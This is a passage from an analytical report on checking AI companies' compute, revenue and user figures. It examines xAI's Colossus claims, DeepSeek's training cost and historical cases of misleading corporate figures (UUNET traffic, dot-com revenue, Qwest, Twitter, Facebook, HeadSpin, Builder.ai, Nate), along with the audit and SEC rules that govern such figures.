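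Some of this evidence depends on the companies' own figures. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI starts from the power figure OpenAI published, so it can't confirm that figure, and the comparison with chip sales is only a rough check on it.

### xAI's claims about Colossus

Elon Musk has made unusually specific claims about xAI's two Memphis data centers, and outsiders have examined both sites closely. On 22 July 2024, he announced that xAI had begun training at Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch's timeline, only 25,000 were running on 11 August, and the number reached 100,000 on 2 September, about six weeks after Musk's announcement.

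The timeline also has 200,000 chips running by February 2025, which matches what Musk said. This agreement is weaker evidence because Epoch based that date partly on statements from Musk and xAI.

The gap was larger at Colossus 2. In January 2026, Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI found only 350 megawatts of cooling capacity in satellite images, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* in Tom's Hardware. Epoch warns that its cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, but even then the site would have had 700 megawatts of cooling, so Musk's claim was almost certainly false when he made it.

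Later evidence suggests that the site grew to about that size. It has no large grid connection and runs on gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimated that there were 59 turbines in mid-May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. The air permit would have been a poor guide to this capacity, because it covered 41 permanent generators that were separate from the temporary turbines and that SpaceX had not yet installed. By August, Epoch put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts. Multiplying by 1.4 gives total power of about 1.3 gigawatts, close to the turbines' estimated capacity.

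Colossus 2 therefore passed one gigawatt at some point between January and August. An error of a few months makes little difference to a forecast several years ahead, but it matters much more when measuring growth over a single year or comparing xAI with its rivals in January.

A passage from SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gives further evidence about the two Memphis sites. According to the passage, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for access to both, with a lower fee in the first two months. The agreement is worth up to about $45 billion over three years, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion of it at any time.

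The payment shows that Colossus has a customer willing to spend a great deal, but not how much computing power Anthropic gets, because the prospectus gives no number of chips, as Martin Cid Magazine points out. If the $15 billion a year paid only for Colossus 1, which Epoch puts at 276,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic would be paying about $6.20 an hour for each one. At $3 an hour, the same money would rent about 570,000, and more than half of them would have to be at Colossus 2.

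The prospectus also says that xAI was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use the same site, so its total capacity is only an upper limit on what xAI could have used for Grok.

### Why is training compute harder to check?

From outside, a data center that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. A developer can also spread a run over several sites or pause it when demand is high. Nobody can photograph a training run, so outsiders have to estimate its size from the hardware, as in the one-gigawatt example, or from the model itself:

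training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that a model adjusts as it learns. During training, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, training would take about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, which is almost exactly the total that OpenAI published.

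OpenAI stopped disclosing these numbers with GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic don't publish such figures for their leading models either. Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, still do.

As a result, even specialists can't say which model took the most computing power to train. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to establish whether any company had carried out a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its best guess in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is that none had by the end of 2025, but it describes its uncertainty as "extremely wide".

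A larger run at OpenAI is hard to rule out because outside estimates of the company's total capacity are not accurate enough to detect whether a tenth of it was used for one model. At 30% utilization, a 100-day run of 10^27 operations, about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would need 195,000 H100-equivalents. That was about 11% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

It can also be unclear which training operations to count toward a model. Outsiders generally believe, though OpenAI has not confirmed it, that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are built on the same base model. If so, GPT-5's training compute could mean only the training added to the base model, or it could include the base model's training as well. A forecaster who mixes the two definitions could see a jump or a decline in training compute that never happened.

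Company accounts only slightly narrow estimates of the computing power used in a training run. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, while Kahn puts the cost of serving its customers at $2.4 billion. If the two figures use compatible definitions, almost three quarters of the spending went elsewhere, mostly to research and development. Research and development includes experiments, failed runs and work on several models, so the size of any one run can't be worked out from the total.

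### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a training run in its technical report for a model called V3, including a training cost of $5.576 million. The following month, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3, many commentators mistook this figure for the full cost of catching up with American developers. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025.

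DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said this covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, buying them would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the published figure.

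The reported chip hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the formula converts to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip hours for this stage, enough for 1.9 × 10^25 operations at the chips' maximum 8-bit speed. The run therefore needed only 17% of the chips' maximum output, which is not implausibly efficient. The figures are consistent with each other, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported its hours honestly.

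DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is useful evidence of how cheaply an experienced team could repeat a training run it already knew how to do. A new developer would also have to pay for the research behind the run, and DeepSeek has not published that cost.

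## How have technology companies' figures misled before?

People misread DeepSeek's training cost by taking a narrow figure for a broad one. In the late 1990s, people made the same kind of mistake with a figure for internet growth, and it lasted for years. Executives, journalists and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that carry data between cities.

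Doubling every 100 days means growing by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, each year. Two researchers at AT&T Labs found a much lower rate. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, put it at about 100% a year, which is a single doubling. The difference compounds quickly:

| Time elapsed | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if traffic doubles every year | Ratio |
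|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.6-fold | 2-fold | 6 |
| 2 years | 158-fold | 4-fold | 39 |
| 3 years | about 2,000-fold | 8-fold | about 250 |

Coffman and Odlyzko later used "doubling" to mean any growth between 70% and 150% a year. At 150%, traffic would grow 16-fold in three years. RHK, a telecommunications consultancy, estimated growth of 200% a year, or 27-fold over the same period. The outside estimates differed, but all were far below 2,000-fold.

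### How one company's estimate became a government statistic

*Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article by Dreazen, traces the first formal mention to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi. The white paper quoted Michael O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, as saying that a "capacity crunch" would continue for quite some time. Inktomi sold caching software, which saves network capacity, so a shortage supported its sales pitch.

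In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* twice repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. One passage attributes it to UUNET, with an endnote that cites only the Inktomi paper, while the introduction states it as fact. The AP then reported the claim with the attribution "the government said", although nobody had added any data. Dreazen found that WorldCom was also the only source for the Federal Communications Commission's use of the figure.

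After that, people could cite the claim without knowing where it came from. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gives two examples from 2000. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that the growth rate proved the supply of fiber could not meet demand for years. Two years later, Hundt told Dreazen that the markets had believed the story "lock, stock and barrel".

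O'Dell and John Sidgmore, the executive in charge of UUNET, seem to have been mostly describing the capacity of UUNET's own network. In *off-topic*, a post to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) draws this conclusion from transcripts. The public, however, heard a statement about traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was distinguishing the two in writing. In an email that Odlyzko cites, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year and capacity was growing eightfold.

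It is harder to tell whether UUNET was dishonest. WorldCom conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied misleading anyone on purpose. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who was then a senior vice president at WorldCom, called the figure an honest description of the demand the company was seeing. But people familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that it routinely counted fiber capacity as traffic. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the *Washington Post* that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. That is 20 doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million, which is false even as a claim about capacity, however defined. The claim probably began as confusion over definitions, which UUNET then had little reason to correct.

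The figure had also once been nearly true. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) reports that American backbones carried 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 and about 1,500 in December 1996. Traffic grew 92-fold in those two years, doubling about every 112 days, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the general public. The growth rate fell back in 1997, the year of the Inktomi paper, so people who used the figure to plan for 2000 were extrapolating from a spurt that had already ended.

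### How outsiders checked it

The National Science Foundation funded the American internet backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic well. Private carriers then took over, and most of them kept their figures to themselves. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore estimated traffic from the networks that did publish statistics and from other circumstantial evidence. Their estimates were 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000. The midpoints imply growth of about 8.5-fold. Had traffic doubled every 100 days from the 1997 midpoint, it would have passed 6 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000.

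A much simpler check, using arithmetic and no new data, would have been enough to reject the claim. If traffic had doubled every three months from the 15 terabytes a month of late 1994, American backbones would have carried about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. That is about 5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 150 million users. Most people connected through modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, usually for less than an hour a day.

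Capacity also grew faster than traffic on individual networks. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, traffic grew 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Britain's academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, and its press release described brisk use of the new link, but daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third. Capacity was therefore a poor measure of traffic, even where the operator reported both honestly.

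Early in 1998 Sidgmore said that WorldCom's internet revenue was roughly doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links grew tenfold. Customers could not have been buying ten times as much, because UUNET would have had to cut its prices by about a factor of five for revenue only to double, and its actual cuts were nowhere near that large.

According to Andrew Odlyzko's summary of what network engineers told him years later, many veterans at large carriers had concluded by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see the traffic their networks exchanged with UUNET, and suppliers told them about equipment deliveries. They kept quiet for various reasons. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, feared that a lower growth figure would make the company look like it was losing market share. Some engineers didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the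 story useful when they asked for bigger budgets.

Until the end of 2000, AT&T's internet service told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, although AT&T's researchers had published the correct rate two years earlier. When Odlyzko corrected the service's managers, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the correct rate meant that its market share was rising. But the belief that it was falling behind had helped the managers get money from headquarters.

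### What the claim did to investment

More than a dozen companies built long-distance networks during the boom. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of optical fiber worldwide in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, and that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. Dreazen puts the share at 2.7% for the United States the following year. Capacity prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two successive years, and most of the long-haul carriers filed for bankruptcy.

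Laying more fiber explains only a small part of the glut. *The Economist*, in a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), calculated that better equipment raised the capacity of each strand 100-fold and that total capacity grew 500-fold, while demand quadrupled. This implies that the amount of fiber grew about fivefold, which matches the growth in fiber miles that Odlyzko counted between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. If traffic had really doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 500-fold in about two and a half years and filled the new networks. Anyone who believed the claim would therefore have expected a shortage of capacity.

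The claim was not the only cause. Investors had plenty of money to spend, and the equipment improved faster than many business plans assumed. Kevin Werbach, another former official at the Federal Communications Commission, told Dreazen that nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks. The internet kept growing throughout, and Odlyzko notes that total revenue from telecommunications services was still rising after the crash. Investors were right about the technology but expected it to need the capacity much sooner than it did.

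### Dot-com revenue

Most internet companies of the period lost money, so investors valued them by sales instead of profits. *Determinants of Revenue Reporting Practices for Internet Firms* (Bowen, Davis and Rajgopal, 2002) examined two ways companies made their sales look larger.

Some technology companies recorded a customer's full payment as revenue when they were in effect acting as an agent for another seller. Priceline, which sold airline tickets and hotel rooms online, reported $152 million of revenue for one quarter but had only $18 million left after paying the airlines and hotels. AI companies' current dispute over gross and net revenue raises the same question of whether to count the full payment or only the company's share.

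The other was barter, in which two websites ran each other's advertisements and each recorded the value of the space it gave away as both revenue and an advertising expense. This increased revenue without changing profit, and the companies didn't need to exchange any cash. According to Tech Monitor, barter made up a quarter of the $5 million annual revenue of Deja.com, an online discussion site, but less than 10% of revenue at Yahoo and less than 6% at CNET. Internet.com left barter out of its revenue on the grounds that it could not otherwise have sold the space. Its chief executive, Alan Meckler, said this hurt the company's stock because competitors who included barter appeared to be doing better.

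Press coverage at the time gave the impression that nearly everyone did this. Bowen and colleagues read the annual reports for 1999 of 272 internet companies and found otherwise:

| Practice | Companies with the opportunity | Companies that disclosed doing it | Share of all 272 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossing up revenue | 52 | 38 | 14% |
| Recording barter as revenue | 125 | 50 | 18% |

The barter figure is a minimum. Only six of the 125 companies said they bartered without counting it as revenue, and the other 69 disclosed nothing either way. If all 69 had recorded barter revenue, the share would be 44%. Most companies that could gross up their revenue did so, but most internet companies could not, because they did not resell other firms' products.

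Grossing up added an average of 148% to online retailers' underlying revenue, but only 9% to that of internet access providers and search sites. Only 14 companies disclosed enough to calculate these averages, and Bowen and colleagues did not trust the amounts enough to use them in their statistical tests.

Those tests compared companies that used the practices with companies that could have but did not. Companies were more likely to inflate revenue by either practice if they were using up their cash faster or if amateur investors discussed them more on the Motley Fool's message boards. Companies that a leading investment bank had taken public were less likely to gross up revenue. The choice of auditor made no visible difference, since 96% of the companies in the barter sample already used one of the five largest accounting firms. The samples were small, at 112 companies for barter and 47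 for grossing up, and most of the results would narrowly fail a conventional test of statistical significance. The evidence was strongest for the link between message board discussion and grossing up.

Inflated revenue appears to have misled investors for a while. In the same study, each additional dollar of quarterly revenue was associated with about $70 of additional market value, after controlling for earnings and assets. Davis (2002), in *The Value Relevance of Revenue for Internet Firms*, found that the market gave less weight to revenue at companies that grossed up or bartered after internet stocks crashed in April 2000. Among companies that used these practices, the market valued revenue more highly where individual investors were more active. Many companies had described the practices in their annual reports, so disclosure alone did not make investors discount the numbers.

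### Capacity swaps

When the fiber glut began to hurt sales, some network companies turned to a form of barter involving far larger sums. Two carriers would each sell the other the right to use part of its network for many years. According to CRN's *Qwest Communications Restates Nearly $1B in Revenue*, Qwest, a large American carrier, recorded its sale immediately but treated the capacity it bought as an investment and spread the cost over several years. If two companies exchanged equal amounts of capacity that neither needed, a seller using Qwest's method would still show higher revenue that quarter.

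According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002), Qwest reported more than $1 billion from sales of network capacity in 2001, over two thirds of it from swaps. Global Crossing, which ran undersea cables, reported $720 million of "cash revenues" from the sale side of swaps in the first half of that year. In June 2000, one of its sales executives had written that she was worried about "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue". Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and Qwest announced that September that it would restate about $950 million.

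The SEC (2004) alleged that Qwest wrongly recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, using backdated contracts and secret side agreements. It also alleged that Qwest's public filings presented one-off sales of capacity and equipment as recurring revenue from data and internet services, while Qwest's staff called those sales "one hit wonders". This hid the one-off sales from investors, who generally discounted such sales because they could not count on them to continue. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

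A small amount of invented revenue can greatly increase a company's reported growth. Suppose a company sold $100 million last year, promised 12% growth and is on track to sell $108 million this year. A $4 million swap would add less than 4% to its revenue but raise its growth rate from 8% to 12%.

### Twitter's users and Facebook's viewers

User figures have also been wrong for less deliberate reasons. In October 2017 Twitter disclosed that it had overstated its monthly active users since late 2014 because it had counted people who used other companies' apps that relied on Digits, a Twitter tool for logging in by text message. It lowered its figure for the second quarter of 2017 from 328 million to 326 million, or by 0.6%. It could not precisely correct the figures from before late 2016 because it no longer had the data.

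A small error in Twitter's user counts concealed a decline in 2017. Twitter reported 328 million users in both the first and second quarters, which looked like a pause in growth, but the corrected figures were 327 million and 326 million.

Twitter disclosed a similar error in April 2022. Three years earlier, it had let people link their accounts to switch between them easily. When someone used the main account, Twitter's system counted every linked account as active. The overstatement reached 1.9 million daily users at the end of 2021, a little under 1% of the total. Both errors arose because Twitter's counting system mishandled a product change, and each lasted about three years before the company disclosed it.

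Facebook's error was much larger. In September 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook had for two years overstated the average time that people spent watching videos. Facebook had added up all the viewing time but divided it only by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds. The size of the resulting error depends on how many people stopped watching sooner:

reported average / true average = all views / views of at least three seconds

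Facebook told a large advertising buyer that it had probably overstated the average viewing time of videos by 60% to 80%. It had divided total viewing time by only the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, so an overstatement of that size would mean that 56% to 63% of views lasted that long. Advertisers who sued the company alleged an overstatement of 150% to 900%, which would mean that only 10% to 40% did. They also alleged that Facebook's engineers had known about the problem for more than a year. Facebook denied wrongdoing and settled for $40 million in 2019.

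The mistake did not affect Facebook's total viewing time or its billing, which helps explain why it lasted. Advertisers could compare their bills with their bank statements, but only Facebook had the viewing records needed to recalculate the average.

### Start-ups that invented their numbers

Private companies can hide more, because they don't publish accounts. HeadSpin, a Californian company that tested mobile apps, reached a valuation of $1.1 billion in 2020. The SEC charged its founder, Manish Lachwani, in August 2021 with inflating revenue since at least 2018. According to the SEC and the Department of Justice, he counted money from companies that had only made enquiries and from customers who had left, and he altered invoices to match. Prosecutors accused him of overstating revenue almost fourfold. HeadSpin's board investigated and uncovered the scheme, and the company then cut its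 valuation to $300 million. Lachwani pleaded guilty to fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2024.

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold software that it said AI would help build. It collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. The *Financial Times* and Bloomberg reported that the company had told lenders to expect about $220 million of revenue for 2024, and that a later review found the figure was about a quarter of that. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other similar amounts for years, often for work that neither did. VerSe denied this. If the report is right, the arrangement was a smaller version of the capacity swap.

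Nate allegedly misreported a capability rather than revenue. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million for an app that promised to complete online purchases automatically. In April 2025 the Department of Justice charged him with fraud. Prosecutors allege that he told investors AI handled nearly all the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand. The Information had reported on the manual work in 2022. Of these cases, this one is the most directly relevant to capability forecasts, because a forecaster who believed Nate would have concluded that reliable shopping agents arrived several years earlier than they did.

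### Size and time to detection

The cases fall into stretched definitions, honest errors and fraud, although some are hard to place.

| Case | Type | Overstatement | Time before correction or exposure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | stretched definition | about sixfold in yearly growth | about 1 year to a published correction, at least 2 more before most people accepted it | outside researchers |
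| Priceline | stretched definition | more than eightfold | about 1 year after its shares began trading | journalists reading its filings |
| Twitter, 2014–2017 | honest error | 0.6% | almost 3 years | the company |
| Twitter, 2019–2022 | honest error | just under 1% | 3 years | the company |
| Facebook | honest error, though advertisers disputed this | 60% to 80% by its own estimate | 2 years | the company |
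| Qwest | fraud, as the SEC alleged | $3.8 billion | about 3 years | investigators and a new auditor |
| HeadSpin | fraud | almost fourfold | about 2 years | its board |
| Builder.ai | alleged fraud | about fourfold | at least 3 years, if the reports are right | a review under new management |
| Nate | alleged fraud | nearly all purchases claimed, almost none automated | several years | journalists, then prosecutors |

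Stretched definitions produced some of the largest distortions, but they were the easiest to find. Priceline's filing, for example, contained both the $152 million and the $18 million figures. Honest errors were mostly small, except for Facebook's. The frauds at start-ups multiplied revenue by about four, perhaps because a founder who invents customers wants a figure large enough to change the valuation.

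An error of less than 1% and a fraud that inflated a figure fourfold each lasted two to three years. How long a false figure lasts seems to depend less on the size of the error than on whether outsiders can see the underlying records. All three honest errors also made the company look better. Three cases are too few to prove a tendency, but managers probably check disappointing numbers more carefully than pleasing ones.

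### The cases nobody caught

This list includes only cases that somebody discovered and leaves out companies that reported accurately, so it can't show how often companies mislead. Bowen and colleagues make the same point about earlier accounting research. Much of it relied on enforcement actions and corrected accounts, which are rare, so its conclusions may not hold for companies in general.

Their own study avoids the problem by starting from every internet company with an annual report and counting how many used each practice. This is why its figure for disclosed use, between 14% and 18%, is so much lower than the press coverage suggested. But it covers only practices that companies disclosed, so it can't measure fraud.

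In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look closely. Qwest, for example, restated its revenue after moving from Andersen to another firm. The researchers compared the number of frauds that emerged at former Andersen clients with the number at other companies, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light and that roughly a tenth of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. These estimates cover public companies and use a broad definition of fraud, so they don't give the probability that a particular AI developer is committing fraud. But they do mean that a lack of known scandals is weak evidence that a company's figures are sound.

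### Which conditions recur at AI companies?

AI developers have much the same incentives. Investors value them largely on revenue and its growth, and they need a great deal of outside money, as did the internet firms most likely to inflate their sales. Meckler's complaint applies too, because a developer that reports net revenue looks smaller beside one that reports gross. Some suppliers now invest in the AI companies that buy from them, so money can return to its source, as it could in the swaps.

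People are also extrapolating from short spurts of growth again. A forecaster who projected Anthropic's spring 2026 growth past the summer slowdown would have repeated the error of those who planned networks in 2000 around 1996 traffic growth. Respectable outlets also still spread mistaken figures, such as OpenAI's supposed $70 billion run rate.

The clearest difference from the carriers of 2001 is demand. They had fiber they could not use, while Anthropic paid extra in the third quarter of 2026 to rent computing power at short notice, which a company with idle capacity would have no reason to do. OpenAI's capacity and revenue also grew at about the same rate between 2023 and 2025, whereas UUNET's capacity grew about five times as fast as WorldCom's internet revenue. OpenAI reported both of its own figures, so this comparison shows only that they are consistent with each other.

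Cash is harder to fake than revenue. Barter and even swaps brought in no net cash. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, so such exchanges are very unlikely to have supplied much of its revenue. Nobody can apply this test to OpenAI until it publishes accounts.

Outsiders can also check more than they could in the 1990s. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, complained in 2001 that there had been no real data on traffic since 1995. Today satellite images, app panels and card payments provide some independent evidence. These sources are best at detecting large discrepancies. They would not reveal that a company's software had miscounted its users by a percent or two, as Twitter's did, or expose an error that only the company has the records to check, as happened at Facebook.

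A delay of two or three years in correcting a figure also matters more for AI companies, because they are growing so fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 86-fold in less than two years. If a developer began miscounting its users at the start of 2025 and the error lasted as long as either of Twitter's, the developer would correct it around the beginning of 2028.

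## Which of these figures do auditors and regulators check?

Auditors check a company's annual accounts and the notes to them, which include recognized revenue and spending on computing power but not run rates, user counts, gigawatts of capacity or training compute. Forecasters therefore use many figures that no auditor has to check.

In an audit, an independent accounting firm checks whether a company's accounts are right. To test revenue, it may read a sample of contracts, ask customers to confirm what they owe, match invoices to bank deposits and check that each sale falls in the right year. The firm then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's results fairly in all material respects. An error is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors often start with a threshold of 0.5% to 1% of revenue, though no rule sets a percentage. For Anthropic's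 2025 accounts, that would be $23 million to $46 million. The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but no guarantee. For example, Qwest had an auditor during the years when, according to the SEC, it wrongly recorded billions of dollars of revenue.

Private companies often pay for audits too, because investors and lenders ask for them, but they usually don't have to publish the results. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because Ed Zitron reported them and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI's run rates had implied revenue of roughly $13 billion for the year, so they also agree with the audited revenue.

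### Reviews of quarterly accounts

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards for companies that sell shares to the American public. Its standard AS 4105 covers reviews of interim accounts, meaning accounts for less than a full year. In a review, accountants question managers and look for numbers that don't fit together, such as revenue that rose while cash from customers fell. They don't normally confirm sales with customers or trace them to invoices.

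The PCAOB says the objective of a review "differs significantly from that of an audit". After a review, the accountants state only whether they know of any material changes that the accounts need. A review could well catch revenue that jumped without a matching rise in cash or computing costs, but it could miss a false figure that is consistent with the other numbers.

SEC rules ordinarily require a company of Anthropic's size to include three years of audited income statements in an S-1, which here means 2023 to 2025. All the 2026 figures are unaudited. Because Anthropic has grown so fast, 88% of the $37.8 billion of revenue it recorded between January 2025 and September 2026 falls in the nine unaudited months of 2026. For a company growing 10% a year, the share would be about 45%.

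Outsiders also can't assume that accountants reviewed the 2026 figures. The SEC requires reviews of listed companies' quarterly reports, but not of interim accounts in a first S-1. Underwriters, the banks that sell the new shares, usually insist on a review anyway. If a company says in a filing that accountants reviewed its interim accounts, it must include their report.

If Anthropic's shares are trading by the end of 2026, its audited accounts for that year should appear by the end of March 2027. An auditor's opinion on its internal controls, such as those over billing, would normally come a year later, because newly public companies get a grace period.

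The notes to the accounts also list remaining performance obligations, which are revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. This figure helps in judging a run rate. Anthropic's was $13.8 billion on 30 September, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, or about two months of revenue at October's run rate of $81 billion. The true total is probably somewhat higher, since accounting rules let companies leave out short contracts and some usage fees. But Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year and that much of Anthropic's revenue is not covered by long-term commitments. Most of the run rate therefore depends on customers continuing to choose Claude.

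### What auditors do about other figures

A company's annual report includes information outside the accounts, such as letters from executives and customer counts. The PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* states that the auditor has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate" this other information. The auditor should still read it and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts.

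That duty gives some protection against a false revenue claim. If an executive wrote that revenue had grown tenfold and the accounts showed sixfold growth, the auditor should notice. The duty gives almost no protection against a false user count, because the accounts contain no user numbers to compare it with.

For registration statements such as Anthropic's S-1, auditors read the whole prospectus under a separate standard because AS 2710 doesn't apply. The underwriters normally also ask the auditors for a comfort letter under AS 6101. Investors can sue underwriters over a misleading prospectus, so the underwriters want evidence that they looked into the numbers. The underwriters circle figures in the prospectus, and the auditors compare them with the company's records and report which ones agree.

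AS 6101 limits accountants to commenting on dollar amounts and percentages from accounting records that the company's financial controls cover, or on amounts calculated directly from those records. They should not comment on figures such as a building's floor space. If Anthropic takes its usage and subscription fees from its accounting records, the accountants could check the arithmetic behind its run rate. They couldn't do the same for a count of active users taken from product logs, or for a data center's power capacity.

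Comfort letters are also private. Forecasters never learn which figures the underwriters asked about, so they can't give a number in a prospectus extra weight by assuming that a letter covers it.

### SEC rules on run rates and user counts

The main American rules for such figures come from the SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, issued in January 2020. It covers performance metrics, such as daily and monthly active users, in the part of a filing where managers explain their results. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020), companies should first check whether an existing rule governs a metric and, if so, follow it in full.

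For other metrics, the SEC generally expects a company to define each one and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it (KPMG, *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics*, 2020). A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and its effect on the numbers, and may need to recalculate earlier figures. Companies should also have controls over how their staff produce the metrics. EY (2020) notes that the guidance explains how existing rules apply and doesn't change them.

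SEC guidance lets each company choose its own definitions, so it helps forecasters compare one company's figures over time but not figures from different companies. If OpenAI were public, it would have to explain what "active" means, but it could still count weekly users while Google counts monthly users.

SEC staff read companies' filings and write to them with questions about how they present their numbers, but they don't go through billing records. In an exchange reproduced by JD Supra, they asked a company why it discussed measures such as subscribers and unique users on earnings calls without giving comparable figures in its filings. Similar correspondence with Anthropic should become public some time after its registration takes effect, and Axios expects it to include the company's case for reporting sales through partners on a gross basis.

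Anthropic's filings meet the main expectations for the run rate. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the formula and a list of cautions, and the company also defines its customer counts. According to Rijo, each of the 11,900 customers counted as above $100,000 brought in that much over the 12 months to September, so Anthropic did not get this count by annualizing one month's bills. Sacra reports that these customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue for the period. That implies total revenue of about $35.3 billion, which matches the quarterly accounts. Outsiders can check a metric this way when it is tied to revenue, but not when it counts users.

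Stricter rules apply to non-GAAP measures, financial figures that depart from U.S. generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Anthropic, for example, reported adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, but it had a GAAP operating loss of $693 million. A company that uses a non-GAAP measure in a filing must present the nearest GAAP figure at least as prominently and list the adjustments between the two.

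SEC staff have also warned that a non-GAAP revenue figure can mislead if a company counts sales gross when GAAP requires net, or the reverse. If OpenAI were publicly listed, it would therefore struggle to publish a "grossed-up" figure to match Anthropic's, though an investor could still calculate one and give it to a reporter.

Companies generally treat run rates and ARR as operating metrics rather than non-GAAP measures, so they don't list the adjustments needed to reconcile these figures with revenue. Forecasters have to work out those adjustments themselves.

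### Will IFRS 18 change this?

Most large economies outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. It requires companies to explain their "management-defined performance measures" in a note to the accounts and reconcile each one with the nearest standard total. Because the measures will be in the notes, auditors will have to check them.

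To qualify, a measure must be a subtotal of income and expenses that the company uses in public to convey management's view of its overall performance. Adjusted operating income qualifies. A run rate doesn't, because it leaves out expenses, and neither does a user count, because it isn't a financial measure.

IFRS 18 won't affect Anthropic, which reports under GAAP, or OpenAI if it does the same. It is more relevant to developers listed outside the US, such as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It will improve their profit figures but won't change their run rates or user counts.

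### Who is liable if a figure is false?

The same run rate can appear in a press release, a leak and an S-1, with different legal consequences.

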